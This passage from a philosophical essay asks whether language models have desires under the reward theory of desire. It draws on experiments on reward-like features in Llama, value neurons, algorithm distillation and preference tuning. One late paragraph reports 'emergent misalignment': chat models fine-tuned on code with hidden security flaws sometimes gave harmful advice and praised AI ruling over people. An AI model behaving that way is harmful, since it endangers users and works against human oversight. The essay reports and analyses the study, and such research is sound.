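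Reward shaped the training data for this transformer, as it did for the student model that copied a reward-trained teacher. But the student was like the cook who had lost his sense of taste. The transformer is more like a cook who has copied his grandmother's habit of tasting the soup and adjusting the salt, and who does something different if the soup changes. The objection that a copied habit isn't a desire has much less force against this transformer, because its training has passed on a way of responding to reward.

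A base model's training differs a good deal from that of Laskin and colleagues' model, which wasn't trained on text. Ordinary text contains records of people learning, such as a forum thread in which someone tries one repair after another until the boiler works, but these are rare and messy compared with thousands of complete learning histories. Whether a language model learns the same ability has to be tested directly.

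### Playing for points in a prompt

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3, Meta's 70-billion-weight model. Their prompt described a game and told the model to get as many points as possible. In each round the model chose left or right, which led to an apple or an orange, then chose left or right again and got its points. The first choice never earned points, so a player who cared only about immediate points would have no reason to prefer one fruit to the other.

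The researchers played the first 7 rounds at random, let Llama play the other 23, and repeated the game 100 times. Llama did better than chance and often found the best route, while a smaller version with 8 billion weights did no better than chance. Demircan and colleagues then compared Llama's choices with those of three simple artificial players. Llama best matched a Q-learner, which counts later points as well as immediate ones. The Q-learner's misfit score was 2,729 (lower is better), compared with 2,864 for a player that counted only immediate points and 5,745 for one that repeated its most frequent choices.

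They examined the model's internal state with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that describe that state as a combination of a few *features* from a long list, in the hope that each feature means one thing. They trained one for each of Llama's 80 layers and looked for features that rose and fell with the Q-learner's temporal-difference error, the fuller form of reward prediction error used in Q-learning. The best match was a feature in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be perfect. It jumped when the researchers changed the payoffs halfway through a game.

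Correlation alone wouldn't show that Llama uses the error feature, so the researchers set it to zero before each choice. Llama then scored worse and played less like a Q-learner. As a control, they switched off the feature in the same layer that was least related to the error, and this didn't make Llama's play less like a Q-learner's. Forcing the error feature to a strongly negative value also weakened the features in later layers that tracked expected points. This is good evidence that the error feature helps to cause the behaviour, but it isn't quite conclusive, because Llama may also have hardly used the control feature. A fairer control would be an unrelated feature that was as active as the error feature.

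Another task complicates this evidence. Instead of playing, Llama read records of 50 Q-learners navigating a 5-by-5 grid and predicted their moves. Its predictions were better when the records showed the true rewards than when the researchers had replaced them with random ones, and worse when the researchers switched off four error-like features in the model.

The other task involved no rewards. Llama read a list of objects such as "cake, horse, gift", generated by walking at random around a hidden network in which each object had four neighbours. The best possible accuracy at predicting the next object was therefore 25 per cent, and Llama reached 24.3 per cent. Here too the researchers found features that resembled temporal-difference errors, but for predictions of which objects would come up later. Switching off the best one lowered accuracy to 18.9 per cent. Llama seems to use this kind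 of calculation to learn about sequences in general, much as the dopamine release in rats tracked prediction errors about a clicker that had nothing to do with food. An error signal of this form is therefore a reward signal only when the thing being predicted is a reward.

Demircan and colleagues also don't specify which version of Llama they used. They describe it as trained only to predict the next token, but Meta released the 70-billion-weight model both as a base model and as a chat model with further training. Their remark that "pretrained LLMs" tend to repeat themselves suggests the base model. If they used the chat model, the later training may have helped to produce the features, and the experiment would provide little evidence about the effects of prediction alone.

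### Neurons that track success

A language model's internal state may also contain a forecast of its own success. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for such a forecast in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* and named what they found after the brain's reward system. A "neuron" here is one of the thousands of numbers that make up the model's state at a given layer.

The researchers trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, using the model's state before it had written any of the answer. The probe needed less than 1 per cent of the neurons, which the researchers called *value neurons*. Given one question that the model would get right and one that it would get wrong, the probe ranked them correctly about 67 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Ranking questions by their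 length gave 62 per cent, so the probe may have relied partly on signs that a question was hard.

The researchers also looked for neurons that respond to changes in the forecast. As a model worked through a mathematics problem, they stopped it at the end of each paragraph and had it finish the solution several times from there. If 3 in 10 attempts succeeded when started before a paragraph and 8 in 10 when started after it, that paragraph was a surprise of +0.5, ignoring any discount for delay. A second probe learned to predict these surprises, again from a small number of neurons, which the researchers called *dopamine neurons*. The activation of one of them rose sharply when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

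To test whether value neurons matter, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent of them to zero, one layer at a time, in a model with 7 billion weights. The model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 across the four layers they tried, compared with 74.6 when they zeroed the same number of neurons at random. In layer 2, where accuracy fell to 37.0, the model's recall of facts barely changed.

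Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The neurons they picked may include some that simply have very large values in the model's internal state, and removing those could disrupt its reasoning for reasons unrelated to reward. They also report the test of factual recall for layer 2 only, so it is unclear whether the model could still recall facts after the removal in layer 5, where the damage to mathematics was much greater and accuracy fell to 1.2 per cent.

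Even if the neurons do forecast success, this isn't enough for the reward theory, because a student can tell that an exam is going badly and not care. A reward signal would have to strengthen whatever led to success, and the experiments don't show this happening inside the model. Xu and colleagues did use dopamine neurons to improve the model's answers, but they did it with a program outside the model, which had the model write four candidates for each next paragraph and kept the one that the probe scored highest. This raised average accuracy across three models to 72.3 per cent, from 66.1 when the program chose at random. Accuracy was 63.5 per cent when candidates were scored by an approximation to DPO's implicit reward, calculated from the probabilities of a reward-trained model and its base model.

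The experiments also provide little evidence about models trained without reward. The researchers zeroed neurons in a model that had gone through reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and they don't identify any of the other models as a base model. They compared two models that different groups had trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning, and found that the value neurons overlapped more than chance would predict. The base model may already have had these neurons, but similar training could explain the overlap too.

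### Does the inner process pass the tests?

The four earlier tests (scoring, dependence, representation and credit) apply to a process inside a network as well as to a training method. The answers below assume that the transformer and Llama learn the way the experiments suggest.

| Test | Laskin's transformer in a new task | Llama playing for points | Llama predicting another player's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
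| Scoring: does the signal score outputs? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the other player's |
| Dependence: does it depend on what the system did? | Yes | Yes, after the random rounds | No |
| Representation: does the system's own representation of an outcome trigger it? | Probably | Probably | Only as part of following someone else's progress |
| Credit: does it strengthen whatever brought the outcome about? | Yes, over several steps | Yes, over two steps | No, since Llama did nothing to bring the outcome about |

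RLHF had trouble with the representation test because the score comes from a separate program and never enters the language model. In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin makes a similar point about simple networks trained with reward. The reward arrives and changes the weights only after the network has produced its output, so it makes no difference to how the network processed the input. Butlin contrasts this with algorithm distillation, in which the transformer reads the reward as part of its input and can connect it with its earlier actions. The reward can affect the transformer's next action only if the transformer represents it in some way.

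The program that runs the dark room writes a 1 in the record when the transformer reaches the right square. This 1 comes from outside the network, like cheese that a person gives a rat, but the network itself turns it into a change in behaviour. The trouble with the rat and the electrode was that the researcher's equipment produced the learning signal directly.

The transformer's weights make it treat a 1 as good in every new task, because it learned from records in which every learner moved towards higher rewards. Llama, by contrast, played for points because the prompt told it to. If the prompt had asked for as few points as possible, a capable model would presumably have treated 9 points as a bad result. If so, Llama has no standing desire for points. It has at most an instrumental desire for them, and it isn't clear what the points would be a means to.

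### Learning from reward or reasoning from a diary?

Someone who reads in her diary "went left, got 9 points" and then goes left may just have drawn a conclusion from the evidence, rather than learned from reward. Arpaly and Schroeder think of reward learning as an unconscious process that strengthens behaviour, and Pober holds that the expectation of reward must come through the reward system and not merely through belief. So a critic can accept that Llama gets better at the game but say that it does so only by reading and reasoning.

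The error-like features are the best evidence that Llama did more than look up the best round so far and repeat it, because that strategy doesn't require keeping track of errors. But a correlation of 0.58 leaves room for other explanations. Looking up the best round was also an easy way to win, since the same choices always earned the same points until the researchers changed the rules. Demircan and colleagues compared Llama with a player that repeats its most frequent choices, but a player that repeats its most successful round would have been a stronger comparison.

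The distinction may matter less for Laskin's transformer, which was trained only on records of actions, observations and rewards and has no general ability to reason in words that could explain its success. Still, its network could in principle calculate where the goal probably is and go there, without strengthening the actions that worked. Laskin and colleagues measured the transformer's behaviour, which isn't enough to tell which of these the network does.

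### Is the model only imitating a learner?

A language model learns to predict text written by people with beliefs and goals. According to *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), a survey of earlier findings, a model predicting the next word can infer and represent properties of the agent who probably produced the text, and these representations then affect what the model writes. Demircan's prompt described Llama as an optimal reinforcement learning agent. Perhaps Llama had an error signal because it was modelling how such an agent would play, just as it followed the Q-learners on the grid.

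This objection combines two claims. The first, that the learning isn't real because it is imitation, seems wrong. Someone who imitates an accountant well enough to add up a new column of figures correctly has still added it up. Laskin's transformer found the rewarded levers even when they were no longer the ones from training, which it could not have done by copying surface patterns in old records. It had to carry out something equivalent to the learning it was imitating.

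The other claim, that any desire belongs to the imagined agent and not to the model, is more plausible. When Llama predicts the moves of a Q-learner, its features track errors in predicting another player's rewards, and few people would say that Llama wants that player to reach the goal. When Llama plays the game itself, its features may still belong to a character set up by the prompt, and a different prompt would produce a character who wants something else. Which entity would have the desire is a separate question. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists a paper by Butlin and others that defends three candidates for the mind associated with a language model. They are a single running conversation and two ways of combining the conversation or the model with a persona.

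Without settling this, a proponent of the reward theory can make some progress by looking for the organisation the theory requires. In Laskin's transformer, that organisation is in the network's weights, and there is no character who could have the desire instead. In Llama, it appears only when a prompt describes a game worth winning, so the character or the conversation is a better candidate than the network for having the desire.

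### What happens when the prompt ends?

Anything a model learns within a prompt disappears with the prompt, so Llama starts a new conversation with no information about which fruit led to more points. An animal's learning changes its brain and can last for years. One possible objection, then, is that in-context learning is too short-lived to give a system desires.

On the reward theory, though, a desire is the disposition to learn from an outcome, and forgetting the lessons doesn't remove it. On this view, a woman with severe amnesia who plays cards every afternoon and forgets by evening which tactics worked still wants to win, if winning sets off a learning signal each time she plays. Laskin's transformer is in much the same position. It starts each new task with an empty record, but its weights guarantee that a reward will have the usual effect. This also makes it unlike the frozen RLHF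 model, which no longer has the program that scored its answers.

The objection is stronger against Llama, because the instruction that made points worth having disappears too. If Llama wanted points during the game, it stopped wanting them when the game ended. A reward theorist might call that a very short desire, or might deny that it was a desire at all because the theory is about standing desires.

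A *language agent* combines a language model with other software, such as files that store its observations and a loop that keeps prompting it. Park and colleagues built a well-known example in 2023, a simulated town of 25 characters. A language model chose each character's next action based on a prompt containing the character's biography, goals and memories. Such an agent can learn that something worked and use this days later, with no change in the model's weights.

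### Butlin's borderline case

Butlin discusses these systems in "The agency in language agents". According to his abstract on PhilPeople, the paper was prompted by the worry that language agents may not be agents at all, since they choose their outputs by querying a language model. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of unsigned course slides, summarises his conclusions. As in his earlier work, he treats sensitivity to instrumental value as the mark of an agent.

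According to the slides, Butlin regards a chatbot without fine-tuning as a borderline case, because the answer depends on whether its in-context learning is systematic enough. A chatbot trained with RLHF qualifies, though its training treats each prompt separately instead of covering whole conversations. The characters in the simulated town qualify too, because their memories and lists of goals let them learn systematically which actions serve those goals. The clearest case is Reflexion, a type of language agent designed to evaluate its own attempts and use the results.

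This is a softer position than in his 2022 paper, where he denied that models trained only on prediction are agents. The two positions are compatible, because the 2022 argument was about the training signal, and in-context learning could supply what that signal lacks. Evidence like Demircan's experiment could settle the borderline case, if the model was a base model. Llama responded to points that came a step later, a small example of sensitivity to instrumental value. The smaller model failed at the same game, which suggests that the answer may vary with model size.

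Butlin doesn't think that being an agent is enough for desire. According to the slides, he uses Radioman to argue that a state is not a desire merely because it combines with beliefs to produce action, and he adds two conditions. First, the system must use the state in practical reasoning, where actions can succeed or fail according to whether they serve the goal. He thinks it is an open empirical question whether language models have learned to do this or merely predict text that resembles it. Second, the system must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. This can happen because a shared reward signal shapes them all, or because frustration leads a person to give up incompatible goals. The characters in the simulated town fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals.

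Laskin's transformer does better on part of the second condition, since the same kind of reward drives everything it learns. But it has only one goal at a time, so it has no set of goals to make coherent. Arpaly and Schroeder don't require coherence, and would count a creature with a single reward and no other concerns as having a desire.

In the 2026 talk, Butlin asks what it would take for an AI system to have *valenced* experiences, which feel good or bad. He proposes that such a state picks out something present or imagined, such as an action or a situation, and motivates the system to pursue or avoid it, perhaps by causing it to learn. He suggests more tentatively that the state should feed into further processing rather than cause action directly. He also requires the state to be conscious. The error feature in Llama fits the functional part of this account fairly well. It responds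 to good and bad surprises and affects later choices through the 46 layers that come after it. The experiments give no evidence about whether it is conscious.

Butlin also finds no reason to think that valenced experience requires continuing reinforcement learning, and he concludes that many of the evaluations inside AI systems are candidates for it. For example, AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players at Go, uses a network that estimates how good a future position would be. These estimates affect which move it plays during a match, when no rewards are arriving and the weights are fixed. The reward theory is stricter, because an evaluation that guides a choice isn't a reward signal if the system doesn't learn from it.

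Butlin cites Oscar Gilg's work on language models' internal representations of how good or bad something is. These representations affect which tasks a model chooses and whether it notices errors. Butlin comments that they seem to come more from modelling personas than from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Models begin to learn about personas during pretraining, from the people who wrote their training text, so on his reading a base model may already have such representations.

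## If two models behave alike, can training history decide which one has desires?

Under the reward theory, the three models that answered the question about the wine stain could differ in whether they have desires, even though they gave the same advice. Many people will find this odd. If two models would write the same words in every conversation, it seems arbitrary to credit only one with a desire because of how it was trained.

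### A player and its mimic

Butlin considers a case of this kind, though he asks whether the systems are agents. A reward-trained game player follows a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Anyone who knows the rule can list many situations with the player's action in each, then train a second network to mimic the player by supervised learning on the list. With a good enough list, the second network plays just as the first does. In the game with two doors, the Q-learner goes right because going right has led to the chest, while the mimic goes right because the list pairs that room with "right".

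People sometimes use such mimics to argue that agency doesn't require reinforcement learning. Butlin accepts that the mimic partly meets each of his conditions taken separately. It has learned to respond differently to different situations, and in a sense it goes right for the sake of the chest, since the chest explains why the Q-learner goes right and therefore what the list contains. But the chest played no part in the mimic's own learning, and the same training program would have taught it to walk into a wall just as readily. The Q-learner's learning did respond to where each door led, so Butlin counts only the Q-learner as an agent.

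A critic could ignore training history and judge each system by what happens inside it when it chooses. Butlin replies that such theories can't easily separate the Atari player from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning at that point. The Atari player picks the move with the highest estimated value, and AlexNet picks the label with the highest probability. The critic could answer that the systems still differ when they choose, because an estimate of future points and a probability of "panda" are about different things.

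In Butlin's account, history also sets a standard of success. Suppose the list has "left" by mistake for a room where the chest is on the right. A mimic that goes left there is doing what its training shaped it to do, whereas a Q-learner that goes left has made an error. Not every history sets a standard. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people isn't what the leak is for. Butlin thinks natural selection and learning do set a standard.

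### The replica in the swamp

Philosophers test historical theories with "swampman", an imaginary being who forms by chance in a swamp as a perfect replica of a living adult. He walks to the adult's house, greets the family and pours himself some juice. Butlin accepts that swampman would not be an agent at first, because no learning produced his habits.

On Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory, Swampman wants juice from his first minute, because his brain contains the same reward system as the original's and desire depends only on how a creature is organised now. Dretske and Butlin, by contrast, make history essential. For a reward theorist, a model's training matters because it is evidence of how the model is now organised.

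The table below shows how the theories differ, using the simplest form of the action theory. Butlin's column is about agency, and the other two are about desire.

| System | Butlin: is it an agent? | Reward theory: does it have desires? | Action theory: does it have desires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learner, still learning | Yes | Yes, if its own representations set off the learning signal | Yes |
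| The same learner with its weights frozen | Yes | No, unless the network contains a reward system | Yes |
| Supervised mimic | No | No, with the same exception | Yes |
| Swampman | Not at first | Yes | Yes |

The reward theorist's claim that swampman has desires needs a qualification. The definition requires that a creature represent the thing it wants, and many philosophers think that representing depends on the past. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) explain that a genuine representation must be capable of being wrong. A theory has to specify what the internal state is supposed to be about, and theories typically do this by appealing to a history of selection. On such a theory, the state swampman enters when he sees juice is not yet about juice, so he can't want juice, although he will drink it.

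The same consideration could separate a base model from a preference-tuned one even if we set aside the question of reward. Millière and Buckner think next-token prediction seems ill-suited to giving a model's internal states the function of tracking the world outside the text. They report an argument that fine-tuning on human preferences can do this, because it favours states that help produce, for instance, factually accurate answers. A base model might then be unable to want a clean tablecloth because none of its states is about tablecloths. Goldstein and Levinstein, however, think prediction already selects for states that track the world, since keeping track of physics helps a model predict the words of a physics textbook.

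Buckner has also proposed a forward-looking theory of representation, on which a state is about whatever the system's own error correction would make it a better indicator of. On this theory, swampman can think about juice as soon as he exists. The theory gives weaker grounds for attributing representations to a language model with frozen weights, because such a model can correct its errors only within a prompt.

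### One weight, two histories

The mimic and the player behave alike but probably differ internally. A very simple model illustrates the case where the internals also match. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and can answer the question about the stain only with "blot" or "rub". Its probability of "blot" is the logistic function of w. At the start, w is −1.39, so the probability is 0.2.

One engineer trains a copy with RLHF, using the rewards from the earlier example (1 for "blot", 0 for "rub", and a β of 1). The best compromise between reward and penalty was a probability of 0.405 for "blot", which the copy reaches when w is −0.39. A second engineer collects 1,000 answers from dry cleaners, 405 of whom recommend blotting, and runs supervised fine-tuning on another copy until the loss stops falling. The loss is lowest when the probability of "blot" is 0.405, so this copy also ends with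 w at −0.39. If the engineers then mix up the two files, no experiment on the models could tell them which was which.

On a historical theory, training history could still determine which of the two models has the desire or goal. Butlin would probably say that neither is an agent, since answering one question is a bandit problem, but the same situation could arise with a longer task, and there he would have to distinguish the two. On the reward theory, neither model has a desire, whatever happened during training, because neither contains anything that would change w in response to a clean tablecloth. This is an advantage of the theory if one thinks that a mind's contents shouldn't depend on its history.

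Large networks with different training histories practically never end up with identical weights, but identical files are common because developers train a model once and copy it onto thousands of machines. Butlin says that his claims concern particular implementations, not abstract algorithms, and most of these copies have never received a reward themselves. Presumably he has to say that they inherit the original's history, as a child's heart inherits its function. Otherwise, hardly any chatbot in use would be an agent on his view.

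But supervised training on a player's moves is also a kind of copying, and Butlin doesn't accept that the mimic inherits any desires. He could reply that copying the file preserves everything that learning put into the network, whereas copying the moves preserves only the behaviour. That is a sensible distinction, but it concerns how the two networks are organised now, so a reward theorist can make it without mentioning history.

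### When the chest changes

The mimic matches a Q-learner that has stopped learning. If the Q-learner is still learning and the chest's reward changes from 10 points to 1, the two soon behave differently. Suppose the Q-learner's estimates are 10 for opening the chest, 9 for the right door and 2 for the left. In the first game after the change, it goes right as usual, opens the chest and lowers that estimate to 1. In the second game it goes right again, and the error for the door is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 9 = −8.1, so the estimate for the right door falls to 0.9. In the third game it goes left. The mimic continues to go right until someone gives it a new list.

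So the two players behaved alike only as long as nothing changed. A reward theorist can agree that desires should show up in behaviour, but will look at how the behaviour changes after good and bad outcomes. An engineer could train a network to copy those changes too, as Laskin and colleagues did with their transformer. On the reward theory, such a network has a much better claim to desires, even though it was trained with an ordinary supervised loss.

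Ned Block's "Blockhead" (1981) is an imaginary machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up its replies in a gigantic table of all possible exchanges. Someone who judges minds by conversation alone has to credit Blockhead with the same mental states as a human speaker, which shows how little behaviour at a single time can reveal. Millière and Buckner point out that language models aren't literally Blockheads, because they can memorise only a limited amount and they write text that appears nowhere in their training data.

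A network that copies a game player in more situations than it could memorize must have some method for working out the moves, which may resemble the player's own. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a model pretrained to predict tokens does nothing else. Concluding that a network can't contain a reward system because it was trained with a supervised loss would be the same mistake. A supervised loss makes a reward system less likely, but only examining the network could rule one out.

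### Do differently trained models behave alike?

The thought experiments assume that supervised training and reward can produce the same behaviour, which is partly true of real language models. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with PPO on a task about politeness. For example, someone has baked a cake, and an expert who privately rates it from one to five stars has to say what they think. The model picks one of eight remarks, made up of four descriptions and their negations.

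The researchers interpreted the choices with a formula from research on polite speech. It scores each remark with a weighted sum of how well it informs the listener, how good it makes the listener feel and how well it conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be seen to have. If we ignore the last part and the cake deserves one star, "terrible" might score −0.2 for information and 1.2 for kindness, while "not amazing" might score −1.0 for information and 2.2 for kindness. With weights of 0.8 on information and 0.2 on kindness, "terrible" scores higher, at 0.08 against −0.36. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, "not amazing" scores higher, at 0.92 against 0.64. The researchers worked backwards from many choices to the weights that best explained them.

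Murthy and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on two sets of preference data, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained every combination with both DPO and PPO, for eight runs in total, and tested the models at regular points during training. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the data or the method, and Qwen put more weight on information than Llama throughout.

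PPO and DPO produced no clear difference in most of the weights. The exception was the impression the speaker wants to give, on a scale from 0 (entirely kind) to 1 (entirely informative). PPO brought all four combinations to about 0.7. DPO took the Qwen models almost to 1 and left the Llama models more balanced, though still closer to informative. Murthy and colleagues caution that the similarity may be partly due to their set-up, because they trained for only one pass through the data and the reward model for PPO had learned from parts of the same two collections.

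By the dependence test, the PPO runs involved reward and the DPO runs, which used borrowed pairs, did not. The resulting models nevertheless had much the same manners. This somewhat supports the objection's premise, although the starting models had already been through their developers' later training, which could have left the same habits in both. The weights also don't measure desire. The original form of the task asks the model what a named person would most likely say, so a model that predicted polite people perfectly would get a polite person's weights without caring about anyone's feelings.

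Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, went further and claimed to find value systems in language models. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They gave each pair to a model 20 times, reversing the order half the time. They then fitted a single scale of value, or *utility*, to the choices. On this scale, each outcome has an average utility and some random variation. If a mug averages 1 and a pen 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the mug about 84 per cent of the time.

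A scale of this sort predicted 92.0 per cent of the GPT-4o choices that were not used to fit it, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. Larger models had fewer circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. They were also more likely to favour the same outcomes when answering open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The researchers could read the utilities from the internal states of a model with 70 billion weights, but hardly at all from those of a model with 1 billion.

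Larger models also had more similar utilities, even when different companies had built them. Mazeika and colleagues hypothesize that overlapping pretraining data produces this agreement. If they are right, the preferences come largely from learning to predict text. Testing this would require comparing each model with its own base version.

The researchers also tried to change a model's preferences, which bears more directly on the question of reward. They simulated a citizens' assembly, with members based on US census profiles, and recorded how its members would choose between outcomes. They then used supervised fine-tuning to make the 8-billion-weight chat version of Llama 3.1 match those choices. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. In open questions, it picked the outcome to which it assigned the highest utility 30.0 per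 cent of the time, down from 36.6. So training on example answers can replace a model's stated preferences and mostly keep their modest connection with its answers to open questions.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude from forced choices that models are acquiring goals and values of their own. But a person who prefers saving a forest to receiving a mug will usually also work harder for the forest. A stricter test would promise a model one of the two outcomes in return for a good essay, and have judges compare the essays written for each. If the essays improved when the prompt asked for more effort but not when it promised the preferred outcome, the model's ranking would look like an opinion that it gives when asked. If the promise did improve the essays, an action theorist would have good evidence of desire. A reward theorist would still want to know whether learning that the forest was safe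 made the model more likely to repeat whatever had saved it, which forced choices don't test.

Supervised training can also change a model's behavior in situations unlike its training examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other chat models on answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then sometimes gave harmful advice or praised the idea of AI ruling over people. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. It largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class.

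The fine-tuning may have made these models more likely to write as a malicious person would in general, without giving them a desire to do harm. Code that secretly endangers its user is the sort of thing such a person writes, and the result with the class suggests this explanation. No one rewarded the models for harm during the fine-tuning, so a reward theorist can accept that the change is real and dangerous and still deny that it is a new desire. GPT-4o had already been through RLHF, though, so the experiment doesn't show what a model with no reward in its past would do.

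### Desire without reward learning

Rival theories give training a much smaller role. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider whether language agents have beliefs and desires under each of the main theories. Their example is one of the 25 characters in the simulated town. The character's starting description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited other residents, asked what they would like to do at the party and used their suggestions in its plans. This behaviour fits the action theory, because the character did what it believed would bring the party about.

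Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini get the same result from interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make good sense of its behaviour. Without a desire about the party, it would be hard to explain what the character's conversations had in common. The two philosophers also apply Jerry Fodor's view that desires are internal states that are about something, cause behaviour, and largely fit everyday generalisations about beliefs and desires. The character's goals are sentences in a text file that helps to determine what it does, so they qualify as desires.

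None of these arguments depends on how the underlying language model was trained. If an engineer replaced it with a base model or one trained with DPO, and the character organised the party just as well, all three conclusions would still hold.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss interpretationism and consider instability the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Small changes in a prompt can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see its outputs as different means to one goal. A base model is probably the least stable, since it will continue a creditor's letter as a creditor and a debtor's letter as a debtor. A model trained with DPO to behave as a helpful assistant is steadier. An interpretationist could therefore credit the DPO model with a desire to help and the base model with none because of how stable their behavior is, regardless of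 whether either received a reward.

Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies to the problem of instability. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that one wants to beat you at chess and another wants to write you a poem. Or one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied behavior. If the first reply is right, a base model could have desires too, though very brief ones. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the matter open, partly because current agents get their goals from the user's prompt and often start each session with no memory of the last.

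On some other theories, as on the reward theory, behaviour isn't enough for desire. On the hedonic theory, desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, so a system without feelings has no desires. *Psychofunctionalism* defines desire by the role it plays in the best scientific account of human psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that a psychofunctionalist may deny desires to language agents because they work so differently from people. Critics call psychofunctionalism chauvinistic because it uses human psychology as the standard for all minds.

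The reward theory faces a similar objection. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine meeting an advanced alien species, and think we could know that the aliens had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious. Suppose, adapting their example, that the aliens hatch with all their skills and never learn from success or failure. They plan years ahead, risk their lives for their young and rebuild their houses after every flood. The reward theory implies that they want nothing. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that the aliens have something that resembles desire but belongs to a different kind, just as a clear, drinkable liquid might turn out not to be H₂O. They could add that such creatures are unlikely, because long-term planning in a changing world requires learning. Even so, it is hard to believe that an alien mother who runs back into a flooded house doesn't want to save her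 child.

This is a real problem, but the action theory has one too, because Radioman seems to want nothing and yet acts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a way to avoid both problems, using Chris Heathwood's distinction between being merely disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. They suggest that a disposition might count as attraction when it comes from reasoning about how to achieve one's basic goals, and not from a compulsion, a habit or a drug. Radioman's habit then isn't a desire and the alien mother's rescue shows one, and neither conclusion depends on reward learning. The suggestion leaves open what makes a goal basic, and a system that someone programmed with a goal would count as having desires as easily as the mother does.

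If it works, Radioman is no longer a special reason to accept the reward theory. The theory would then rest mainly on Schroeder's claim that one brain system lies behind action, pleasure and attention in human beings. This is a claim about what desire is in people. Engineers can build models that keep the behaviour without the reward learning, but there are no people like that. The evidence for the theory has therefore never covered a base model or a DPO-trained model that behaved in every way as if it wanted something.
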